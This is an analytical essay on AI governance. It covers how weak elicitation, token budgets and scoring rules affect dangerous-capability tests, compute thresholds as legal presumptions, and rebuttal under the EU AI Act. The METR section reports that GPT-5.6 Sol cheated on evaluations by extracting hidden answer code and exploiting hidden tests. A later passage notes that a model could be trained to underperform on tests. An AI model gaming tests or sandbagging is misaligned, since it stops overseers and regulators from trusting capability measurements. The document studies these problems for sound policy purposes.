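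Larger token budgets do not always help in cyber security either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on the Cybench benchmark, but a much larger budget barely improved its performance. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of the budget for each model and type of task.

The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers and counted an attempt as successful if any answer was correct. Compared with counting only the first submission, this raised scores by amounts ranging from 11% on FrontierMath to 71% on Humanity's Last Exam. When the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, their score on Humanity's Last Exam doubled.

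That way of counting is more realistic for some attackers than for others. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not find out for days which of several answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. A law that defines its trigger as a success rate per attempt should therefore state how many tokens and submissions one attempt includes, and whether the model gets feedback.

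The gap between weak and strong testing also seems to be growing. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra computing. Over the past year, the horizon of the best models rose about 60% more steeply when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An allowance for under-elicitation based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

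Evaluators can also fail to get a clear measurement from a model that is plainly capable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

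GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

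| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A model that copies the answer may or may not be able to do the work, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, and counting it as a success can overstate it. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have obtained different figures from the same model.

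GPT-5.6's ranking depends on how its cheating is scored. When cheating counts as failure, the model ranks roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate of the model's time horizon is more than 20 times the lowest, and is too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusions may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to them.

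Suppose a law set its trigger at a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. If cheating is scored as failure, the estimate is below the trigger, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 40 hours. If cheating is left out, the estimate is above the trigger, but the interval starts at 13 hours. Neither result would let a regulator prove at that confidence level that the model had reached the trigger, or let OpenAI prove that it hadn't. Lawmakers could prevent a dispute over scoring by fixing the method in advance, but they would still need a test that was harder to cheat on.

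### Correcting M's bound

A simple correction shows how much under-elicitation matters for M. Let e be the evaluators' success rate with a model divided by the rate a skilled user would get. The user's rate is then the evaluators' rate divided by e, and the same applies to the upper confidence bound:

corrected bound = tested bound / e.

M's tested bound after 100 failures is 2.95%. If the evaluators got half the success rate a skilled user would (e = 0.5), the corrected bound is 5.9%. To get the corrected bound below the 1% trigger, the developer needs a tested bound below 0.5%, which takes 598 trials without a success instead of 299.

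| e | M's corrected bound after 100 failures | Clean trials needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95% | 299 |
| 0.8 | 3.7% | 373 |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 598 |
| 0.2 | 14.8% | 1,497 |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 2,995 |

An e of 0.5 is realistic. A test that allowed only one answer per question on Humanity's Last Exam would have about that e if real users could keep trying and learn whether each answer was right. In the Project Naptime tests, the original evaluators' e was at most 0.07. With that e, M's corrected bound would be 42%, and its developer would need about 4,250 clean trials.

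If evaluators elicit more from a model than a skilled user could, e is above 1 and they need fewer trials. But Barnett and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that evaluations were that good.

More trials of the same kind do not help if nobody can say how low e might be. After 2,995 failures, M's developer could say that M is below the trigger if e is at least 0.1, but the failures do not show whether it is. For The Last Ones, e is zero when the budget is below 30 million tokens, so no number of failures at that budget sets any limit on what a skilled user could do.

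To estimate e, evaluators can test the same model with ordinary and much stronger elicitation and compare the success rates. This is difficult for M, because two success rates of zero have no meaningful ratio. Evaluators would have to use similar but easier tasks on which M sometimes succeeds, and assume that the ratio also holds for the dangerous task. If the dangerous task is longer, its e is probably lower, since small budgets cut off the longest tasks first. The stronger method may also fall short of what a skilled user could do, in which case the true e is lower still.

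Better elicitation can be affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a cyber run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, 598 runs would cost about $6,000. Trials with human participants and tasks that need billions of tokens would cost far more.

### Who benefits from a weak test

When a regulator has to prove danger, weak elicitation favours the developer. Suppose a skilled user would succeed with a model 5% of the time, five times the trigger, and the regulator needs at least four successes in 100 trials to prove its case. The regulator has a 74% chance of getting them with full elicitation, but only a 24% chance if testing achieves half the skilled user's success rate (e = 0.5).

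When the developer has to prove safety, weak elicitation should count against it, because the developer needs more trials when e is lower. But this happens only if someone checks the elicitation effort. A law might clear any model after 299 clean trials, however the developer ran them. With full elicitation, a model with which a skilled user would succeed 2% of the time, twice the trigger, would pass only 0.2% of the time. At an e of 0.1 it would pass 55% of the time, so a developer that formally bears the burden of persuasion could meet it by testing badly.

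A presumption based on training compute does not depend on elicitation until the developer offers test results to rebut it. Those results may understate what the model can do. This problem is worst under a disappearing presumption, which drops out once the developer produces enough contrary evidence.

Under any of these rules, it matters who has to prove that the elicitation was good enough. To show that e was low, a regulator needs records of the prompts, tools and budgets, which the developer usually holds. *Declare and Justify* (2024) recommends that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate. The developer would then have to prove adequate elicitation even where the regulator has to prove danger.

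Developers have reasons to test weakly. A footnote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer that wants its model to appear less dangerous could deliberately train it to underperform. A developer can also get a low score without deceiving anyone, by testing with default tools and a modest budget, which are easy to defend as normal practice.

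Competition adds to the problem. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that when testing is voluntary, rivalry between developers could discourage strong methods. They also model what weak tests do to an early warning system. In the simplest version, a model has passed a danger threshold by a distance d, and the tests detect danger at a constant rate r for each unit of that distance. The probability that the tests miss the crossing is

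exp(−r × d).

With d = 2 and r = 0.5, the tests miss it 37% of the time. Tests half as sensitive miss it 61% of the time. A model that has only just passed the threshold is the easiest to miss, so weaker tests also lengthen the delay before anyone notices. These values are invented, and Bova and colleagues accept that the real ones would be hard to estimate.

### Safety margins

A regulator can allow for weak elicitation by setting the test limit below the legal trigger. With a fourfold margin, M's tested bound would have to be below 0.25%, which takes 1,197 clean trials. That margin is large enough if e is at least 0.25, but it would have been far too small for the original tests of GPT-4 Turbo.

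A fixed margin also makes harmless models more likely to fail the test. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of trials has about a 70% chance of at least one success in 1,197 trials, compared with 26% in 299. A fixed margin gives developers no reason to improve their elicitation, because a developer who elicits everything a user could get faces the same limit as one who elicits a quarter of it. A regulator could instead reduce the margin for developers who show that their elicitation is strong, and apply the full margin to the rest.

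Evaluators need some basis for the size of the margin. Balesni and colleagues accept that evaluators may fall short of a model's ceiling if they know how to extrapolate to it, for example from the past rate of improvement in elicitation techniques, but note that this science is at an early stage. The right margin would also change after release, as users find better methods and falling prices let them afford larger budgets. No margin helps if the test makes success impossible, as a small budget did on The Last Ones.

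### Minimum standards for elicitation

Lawmakers can also directly regulate how much effort developers put into elicitation. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign, defines elicitation as technical work that helps measure all the capabilities users could probably obtain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. The methods must match the resources of potential attackers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. Developers can, for example, adjust the computing budget, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

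The comparison with potential attackers is useful because it sets a target for e. "State of the art" is vaguer. Under that standard, regulators don't have to update a list of techniques every few months, but they and developers are left to argue about what currently qualifies. The Code reduces this difficulty a little by requiring signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and to justify their choice of methods if the EU's AI Office asks.

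AISI is developing a more exact standard, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Evaluators would check whether increasing a model's budget still lets it solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as having levelled off if it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, or less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. All ten models they examined on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit in AISI's tests of simulated network attacks, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

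This standard has a gap that affects M. A model that fails every trial has a level score of zero, whether it lacks the capability or only needs a larger budget. For example, the completion rate on The Last Ones would have looked level at any budget up to 30 million tokens. For models like M, evaluators would need to track partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, or apply the standard to easier tasks of the same kind.

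A budget standard also addresses only one cause of under-elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats prompts and external tools as further ways to improve a model's performance after training. Evaluators could vary these one at a time, as they do with budgets, and report how much each change adds. A developer whose last few changes added nothing would have a better argument that e is high than one that tried only one setup.

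### Outside replication

The EU Code treats successful reproduction by independent third parties as a sign that an evaluation is reliable. Repeating the same procedure can expose a careless or selectively reported result, but it will also repeat any failure to elicit the model's full capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a more useful check, in which outside assessors test a developer's claims with their own methods.

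Suppose each of two teams would miss a dangerous capability 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both would fail for the same reason, such as a low token limit, the chance that both miss it stays close to 30%.

Outsiders need enough access to do better than the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- At the first level, evaluators can only query the model and receive little information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
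- The second level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and much more information, and might suit a release with significantly greater capabilities.
- The third level gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. It might suit a release that depends on the test results.

Charnock and colleagues offer these levels partly because the EU Code requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Deeper access takes up staff time and increases the risk that company secrets or dangerous methods leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts. Outsiders also need continued access to the same version of a model, because they cannot replicate a result once the developer has replaced that version.

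METR had fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided a version without safety restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's own agent software. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law that relied on outside replication would have to give evaluators the right to report their findings to the regulator without the developer's approval.

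## Training compute as grounds for a presumption

A presumption is only as good as the basic fact that triggers it. The US rule for coal miners relied on years of work in the mines. Employment records exist before anyone files a claim and are hard to dispute, and long exposure to coal dust makes it likely that work caused the disease. A basic fact about an AI model must likewise be available to a regulator early, hard for developers to dispute, and correlated with dangerous capability.

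Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute as the grounds for a presumption. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Compute can be known early and is fairly hard to dispute, but it is only loosely linked to danger.

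### How developers count compute

A developer can calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. In Heim and Koessler's example, one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real chips run below full speed, so the developer has to adjust for that.

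It can also count from the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer knows these quantities approximately before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips and prepare the data. It cannot test what the model can do until the model exists. A law based on compute can therefore require a developer to secure the model's weights, for example, before anyone knows whether they are worth stealing. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify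 regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, the main training run.

There is less agreement on which compute to count. The EU AI Act's recitals count compute from every activity intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Those figures are from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, so leaving it out would now make a bigger difference. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, asks the Commission to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic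 data, arguing that developers discard much of this data and cannot separate out the compute used for the part they keep.

No standard method of counting training compute existed when Heim and Koessler wrote. They considered the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% counting error equals about two months of growth. But an error of that size could still put a model close to the threshold on the wrong side of it.

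*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on self-reporting, so a developer supplies the basic fact that will be used against it. Heim and Koessler think that cloud companies could verify the reported figures without revealing a developer's secrets.

Outsiders have to make rough estimates of a model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Without access to the developer's records, a regulator could end up disputing the basic fact as well as the presumed one.

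### How many models are above the threshold

In its latest count, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It lists another 22 that are probably below the threshold but that it cannot confidently rule out. It rates nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative.

The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the number today is probably much higher. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two such models a month on average in 2024. Published totals also differ because people count different things. For example, Epoch AI counts all fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, while a count of every released version would be far larger.

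*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the threshold.

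### Large models that are not dangerous

Training compute measures how much work went into a model, not how well the model turned out. A developer can waste compute on poor data or an inefficient design, or use it for abilities that have little to do with the danger in question. Epoch AI's list includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, whose training compute is weak evidence that they could help someone write malware.

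Older models are another source of false alarms. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the level of capability being presumed rises each year while the compute threshold stays fixed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It was among the most advanced models at release and is now far from that, but its estimated training compute still puts it above the threshold.

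A fixed trigger, such as the 1% success rate for model M, does not have this problem. A model that was above it in 2023 is still above it. The case for raising the compute threshold then requires evidence that models of this size are less dangerous than lawmakers feared, or that society has become better at defending itself. Heim and Koessler mention both possibilities.

A presumption can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. The 4.8% threshold treats a false clearance as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, two dangerous models among Epoch AI's 33 would be enough to justify presuming that all of them are dangerous in the absence of other evidence. The presumption would be wrong about the other 31, so their developers would need a quick and affordable way to rebut it.

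### Dangerous models below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in one year would take 5 × 10²⁴ two years later, half the EU threshold. The effect appears in Epoch AI's estimates, in which Qwen-2.5 72B had the benchmark scores expected of a model with almost twice its compute, and DeepSeek-V2 had those expected of a model with 4.6 times its compute. These benchmarks measure general ability, so they do not show that either model was dangerous.

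A developer can also save training compute by building on an existing model or by using more compute when the model is in use. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute several techniques save for the same level of capability.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs) | Up to about 10 times |
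| Expanding a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch | 20% to 76% |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer | About 100 times |

A distilled model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train could therefore perform like one that took 5 × 10²⁵ from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings. Fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can also raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

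Compute used to generate answers is the hardest to fit into a rule about training, because users can increase it after release. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, larger token budgets let models complete much longer tasks with no change in their training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing and past compute rules and found none that attaches a duty to this kind of compute. Its cost limits who can use it. A company serving millions of customers may be unable to afford 1,000 times more compute per answer, but an attacker who needs only one working answer might pay for it. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance is falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year.

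Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is still hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress that regulators can follow, not as evasion. This is a good answer for developers who train from scratch, but it is less convincing for distillation, which lets a developer stay below the threshold while losing little capability.

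Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI found no biology model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a model trained with only 10²⁴. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold for one field covers more of that field's specialised models without also covering ordinary chatbots.

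### Presumptions and scope rules

California's SB 53 also uses compute, but to define which models it covers rather than to create a presumption. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law imposes duties on developers of these models, and more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition does not mention capability, so a developer cannot avoid it by showing that its model is weak.

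Suppose M's 100 failures were the only evidence about its capability. The table shows how its position would depend on its training compute.

| M's training compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | No presumption, though the Commission could still designate M | Not covered |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | Presumption applies, and the developer may try to rebut it | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumption applies, and the developer may try to rebut it | Covered, whatever the tests found |

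Under SB 53, the 100 failures make no difference in any row. Ignoring them avoids arguments about elicitation and sample size, but it leaves no way to exempt a harmless model above the compute threshold or cover a dangerous one below it. Those errors matter less when the duties are light. Having to publish a safety framework and report incidents is a small burden on the developer of a harmless model, but a ban on release under the same definition would be hard to defend.

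According to Pistillo and Villalobos, California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether lawmakers should rely on cost and computation at all, or should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

### Proposals to change the threshold

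Heim and Koessler would keep compute as a first filter, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also recommend in their work on risk thresholds. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that the developer could remove them later if they proved unnecessary. This is close to a rebuttable presumption, and how well it works depends mostly on the quality of the later tests.

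The industry submission accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but wants the EU threshold raised to 10²⁶. Of the 25 models with a figure in Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above that level. The change would remove many false alarms, but it would also reverse the burden for every model between the current threshold and 10²⁶. The Commission would have to make a case for designating each one, whereas today the developer has to make a case for release from the presumption. The effect would also be short-lived, because training compute is growing fivefold a year, which means the largest runs increase tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030.

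Pistillo and Villalobos would rather close the loopholes. They recommend that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and that both US and EU rules account for the training compute that developers save by reusing or expanding models, or by using more compute to generate answers. A regulator might, for instance, treat a distilled model as having used ten times its actual compute. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but a compute measure becomes easier to dispute as it tracks capability more closely. The regulator would be replacing a count with an estimate, and a developer could fairly argue that distillation had saved much less compute than the regulator assumed.

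The industry submission warns that if every addition of compute counts, a small company could push a model over the threshold with a minor modification, and some companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay below it.

Another proposal is to replace compute with capability tests. The industry submission describes these tests as the best measure in principle, but proposes making them optional for now because benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards. Developers would have little reason to choose an optional test unless it helped them, so it would reduce false alarms without catching dangerous models below the compute threshold. A mandatory test would catch some of those models, but it could not serve as an early basic fact, and the law would still need a rule for who bears the burden of proof when the result was unresolved.

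Company size is easy to check from a firm's accounts, and a size threshold protects small businesses from heavy costs. But size is a poor indicator of a model's capability, since large companies also release weak models and small companies can distil strong ones. Size therefore works better as an additional condition, as in SB 53's revenue test, than as grounds for presuming that a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would identify the most widely used models, but only after release.

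The Commission can change the EU threshold as technology develops, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no automatic formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews with advice from expert groups. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although enforcement was due to begin that August. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* listed it as in force.

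## How a developer rebuts the presumption under the EU AI Act

A developer whose model passes the EU's compute threshold can ask the European Commission to accept that the presumption is wrong for that model. The Act treats a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" as a model with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A successful rebuttal removes these extra duties, but the provider must still document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemptions for open-source models listed in the Commission's *General FAQ* do not apply to models with systemic risk.

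The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, appears to have left the rebuttal procedure in Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* web pages show the Act as amended and label the passages that the Omnibus changed, but neither article has such a label. The Omnibus became applicable on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, among other changes, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

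### From notification to decision

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 sets out the steps that follow:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, the provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks.
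3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. If it rejects them, the model keeps its classification.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these steps, mainly in paragraphs 33 to 42. The Commission published the official text in all 24 EU languages on 18 July 2025, on a page titled *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). That page listed no revision as of May 2026. Mayer Brown gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on this subject, but one is exactly a year after the original and may be an error.

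The two-week period can start before the model is trained, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission then, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their compute use in case the model crosses the threshold later.

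Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

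A slow decision by the Commission therefore burdens the developer, mostly through the staff time and money it spends on compliance. This is less severe than having to hold the model back until the Commission decides, because the duties do not forbid release.

### What the developer has to prove

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The first argument is the obvious one for a provider whose model has merely crossed the compute threshold. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot present systemic risk.

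The most natural reading of Article 52(3) is that the provider loses if doubt remains, and so bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. The Commission rejects the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. The Commission also places the "burden of adducing evidence" on the provider. Read alone, that phrase describes only a burden of production, and might suggest that the presumption disappears once the provider offers credible evidence.

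It is less clear how convinced the Commission must be, and neither the Act nor the guidelines give a probability. Under the guidelines, a provider that disputes its model's capabilities needs arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Digital Markets Act has a similar test for large online platforms that contest the presumption that they are "gatekeepers", which have special duties towards competitors and users. The word "manifestly" suggests that a provider will lose a close case, although calling a presumption into question sounds easier than disproving it.

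A strict standard is easier to defend for these duties than for a ban on release, because a false alarm does less harm when the provider can keep selling the model. But a provider could object that "manifestly" appears in neither Article 51 nor Article 52. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Quinn Emanuel believes the Commission has broad discretion to accept or reject rebuttals. Judges would probably defer to the Commission's reading of benchmark scores, but they would decide for themselves what standard of proof the Act requires.

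The Commission expects providers to submit with their notification whatever they know about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A provider can forecast these results by testing smaller models and extrapolating to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe other features that affect capability, such as the model's size, its training data and techniques, and the tools it is expected to use. These details would help the Commission notice a suspicious forecast, such as one far below the scores of existing models with similar size and training.

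Even after a developer offers other evidence, the Commission still considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold and how strongly that compute suggests the model is among the most advanced. A developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has a stronger case than one whose model used 10²⁷, even if the two models have the same benchmark scores.

If a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for removing its classification, because the provider still has to assess and control the risk continuously. The provider can use mitigations to meet its duties once the model is classified. In safety-case terms, a provider can support a rebuttal by arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm, but not by arguing that its safeguards would stop an attacker.

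A filter that blocks dangerous answers is plainly a mitigation, but changes to training are harder to classify. Removing virology papers from the training data may prevent the model from ever acquiring the dangerous knowledge, and the Commission lists data curation among the relevant evidence about capability. But the developer would still have to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and a model trained without those papers might still match the best models at programming and mathematics.

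### Comparison with the frontier

A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to change over time. A developer therefore has to show that its model is less capable than those models, which is different from showing that it is harmless.

Proving that a model is behind the frontier can be much easier than proving that it is below the trigger. Suppose the most advanced models succeed at a dangerous task 30% of the time. A model with the same success rate would fail nine independent trials in a row only about 4% of the time, so nine straight failures are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that model M's rate is below 30%. Showing that M's rate is below the 1% trigger takes 299 straight failures. M's existing 100 failures would be strong evidence that it is behind the frontier on this task, but they don't establish whether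 it is below the trigger.

The same 100 failures would not show that M is less capable than the most advanced models if those models also failed every trial. M would then match them on this task, and its developer would need to show a gap elsewhere.

A comparison is fair only if both models receive similar elicitation. If a developer tested its model with a small budget and compared the result with a rival's score obtained with a large budget, part of the gap would come from the difference in budgets. The Commission could ask for results at matching budgets, but developers may have access only to published scores for their rivals' models.

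There is also little guidance on how large the gap must be, or in which skills. The Commission can specify benchmarks through further legislation. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated experts working on methods for categorising models between September 2024 and June 2025 (JRC, 2025). Their work informed the guidelines, but the paragraphs on rebuttal contain no benchmark or minimum gap. Nor do they settle whether a model that is average overall but equal to the best at hacking has high-impact capabilities. There is a good safety reason to compare models skill by skill, because an average score would hide the ability that matters most for cyber attacks.

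The moving comparison is also hard to reconcile with the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2). Most of the models that Kumar and Manning expect to pass the threshold by the end of 2028 cannot be among the most advanced. If the Commission applied the definition literally, successful rebuttals could become routine, but if it kept them exceptional, it would impose the extra duties on many models that do not meet the definition. Raising the compute threshold would ease this conflict, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

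*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "moving target problem". As new models appear, older ones can lose their classification even though their risks and uses have not changed. If progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

Because the definition compares a model with the frontier, a model released in 2028 with the abilities of the best 2026 models could be well behind, and its developer could rebut the presumption even if a novice could use the model to make a weapon. It is less clear whether a model that is already classified can lose that status as the frontier advances. The Commission compares a model with the frontier at the time of notification, and Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission itself designated. A provider whose arguments failed, or who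 never made any, has no express route to reassessment once better models appear.

### Whether systemic risk needs its own proof

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of its conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. This suggests that the capabilities alone are enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that they are necessary but not sufficient, because the article, read together with the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, also requires a risk that is significant, specific to those capabilities and able to spread at scale to the products and services built on the model. Otherwise, every frontier model would be classified as having systemic risk, even one that posed no such risk.

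Article 52(2) gives this reading some support because it lets a provider argue that its model does not present systemic risks, not merely that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission also accepts that a model could have the capabilities without the risk, but treats this as an exception that the provider must establish. Even if Hacker and colleagues are right that compute creates a presumption about only one part of systemic risk, Article 52(3) still requires the provider to demonstrate that the risk is absent.

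A model with near-perfect guardrails has been offered as an example of a harmless frontier model, but the Commission refuses to count mitigations when classifying models. The Commission's position is safer, since guardrails can fail and anyone who steals the weights can remove them. However, it leaves the provider of a frontier model with few obvious arguments, and the guidelines give no example of one that would succeed.

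On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task with an older model and a 21% chance with a frontier model. The risk is high with both, but it would not count as systemic because the difference is small.

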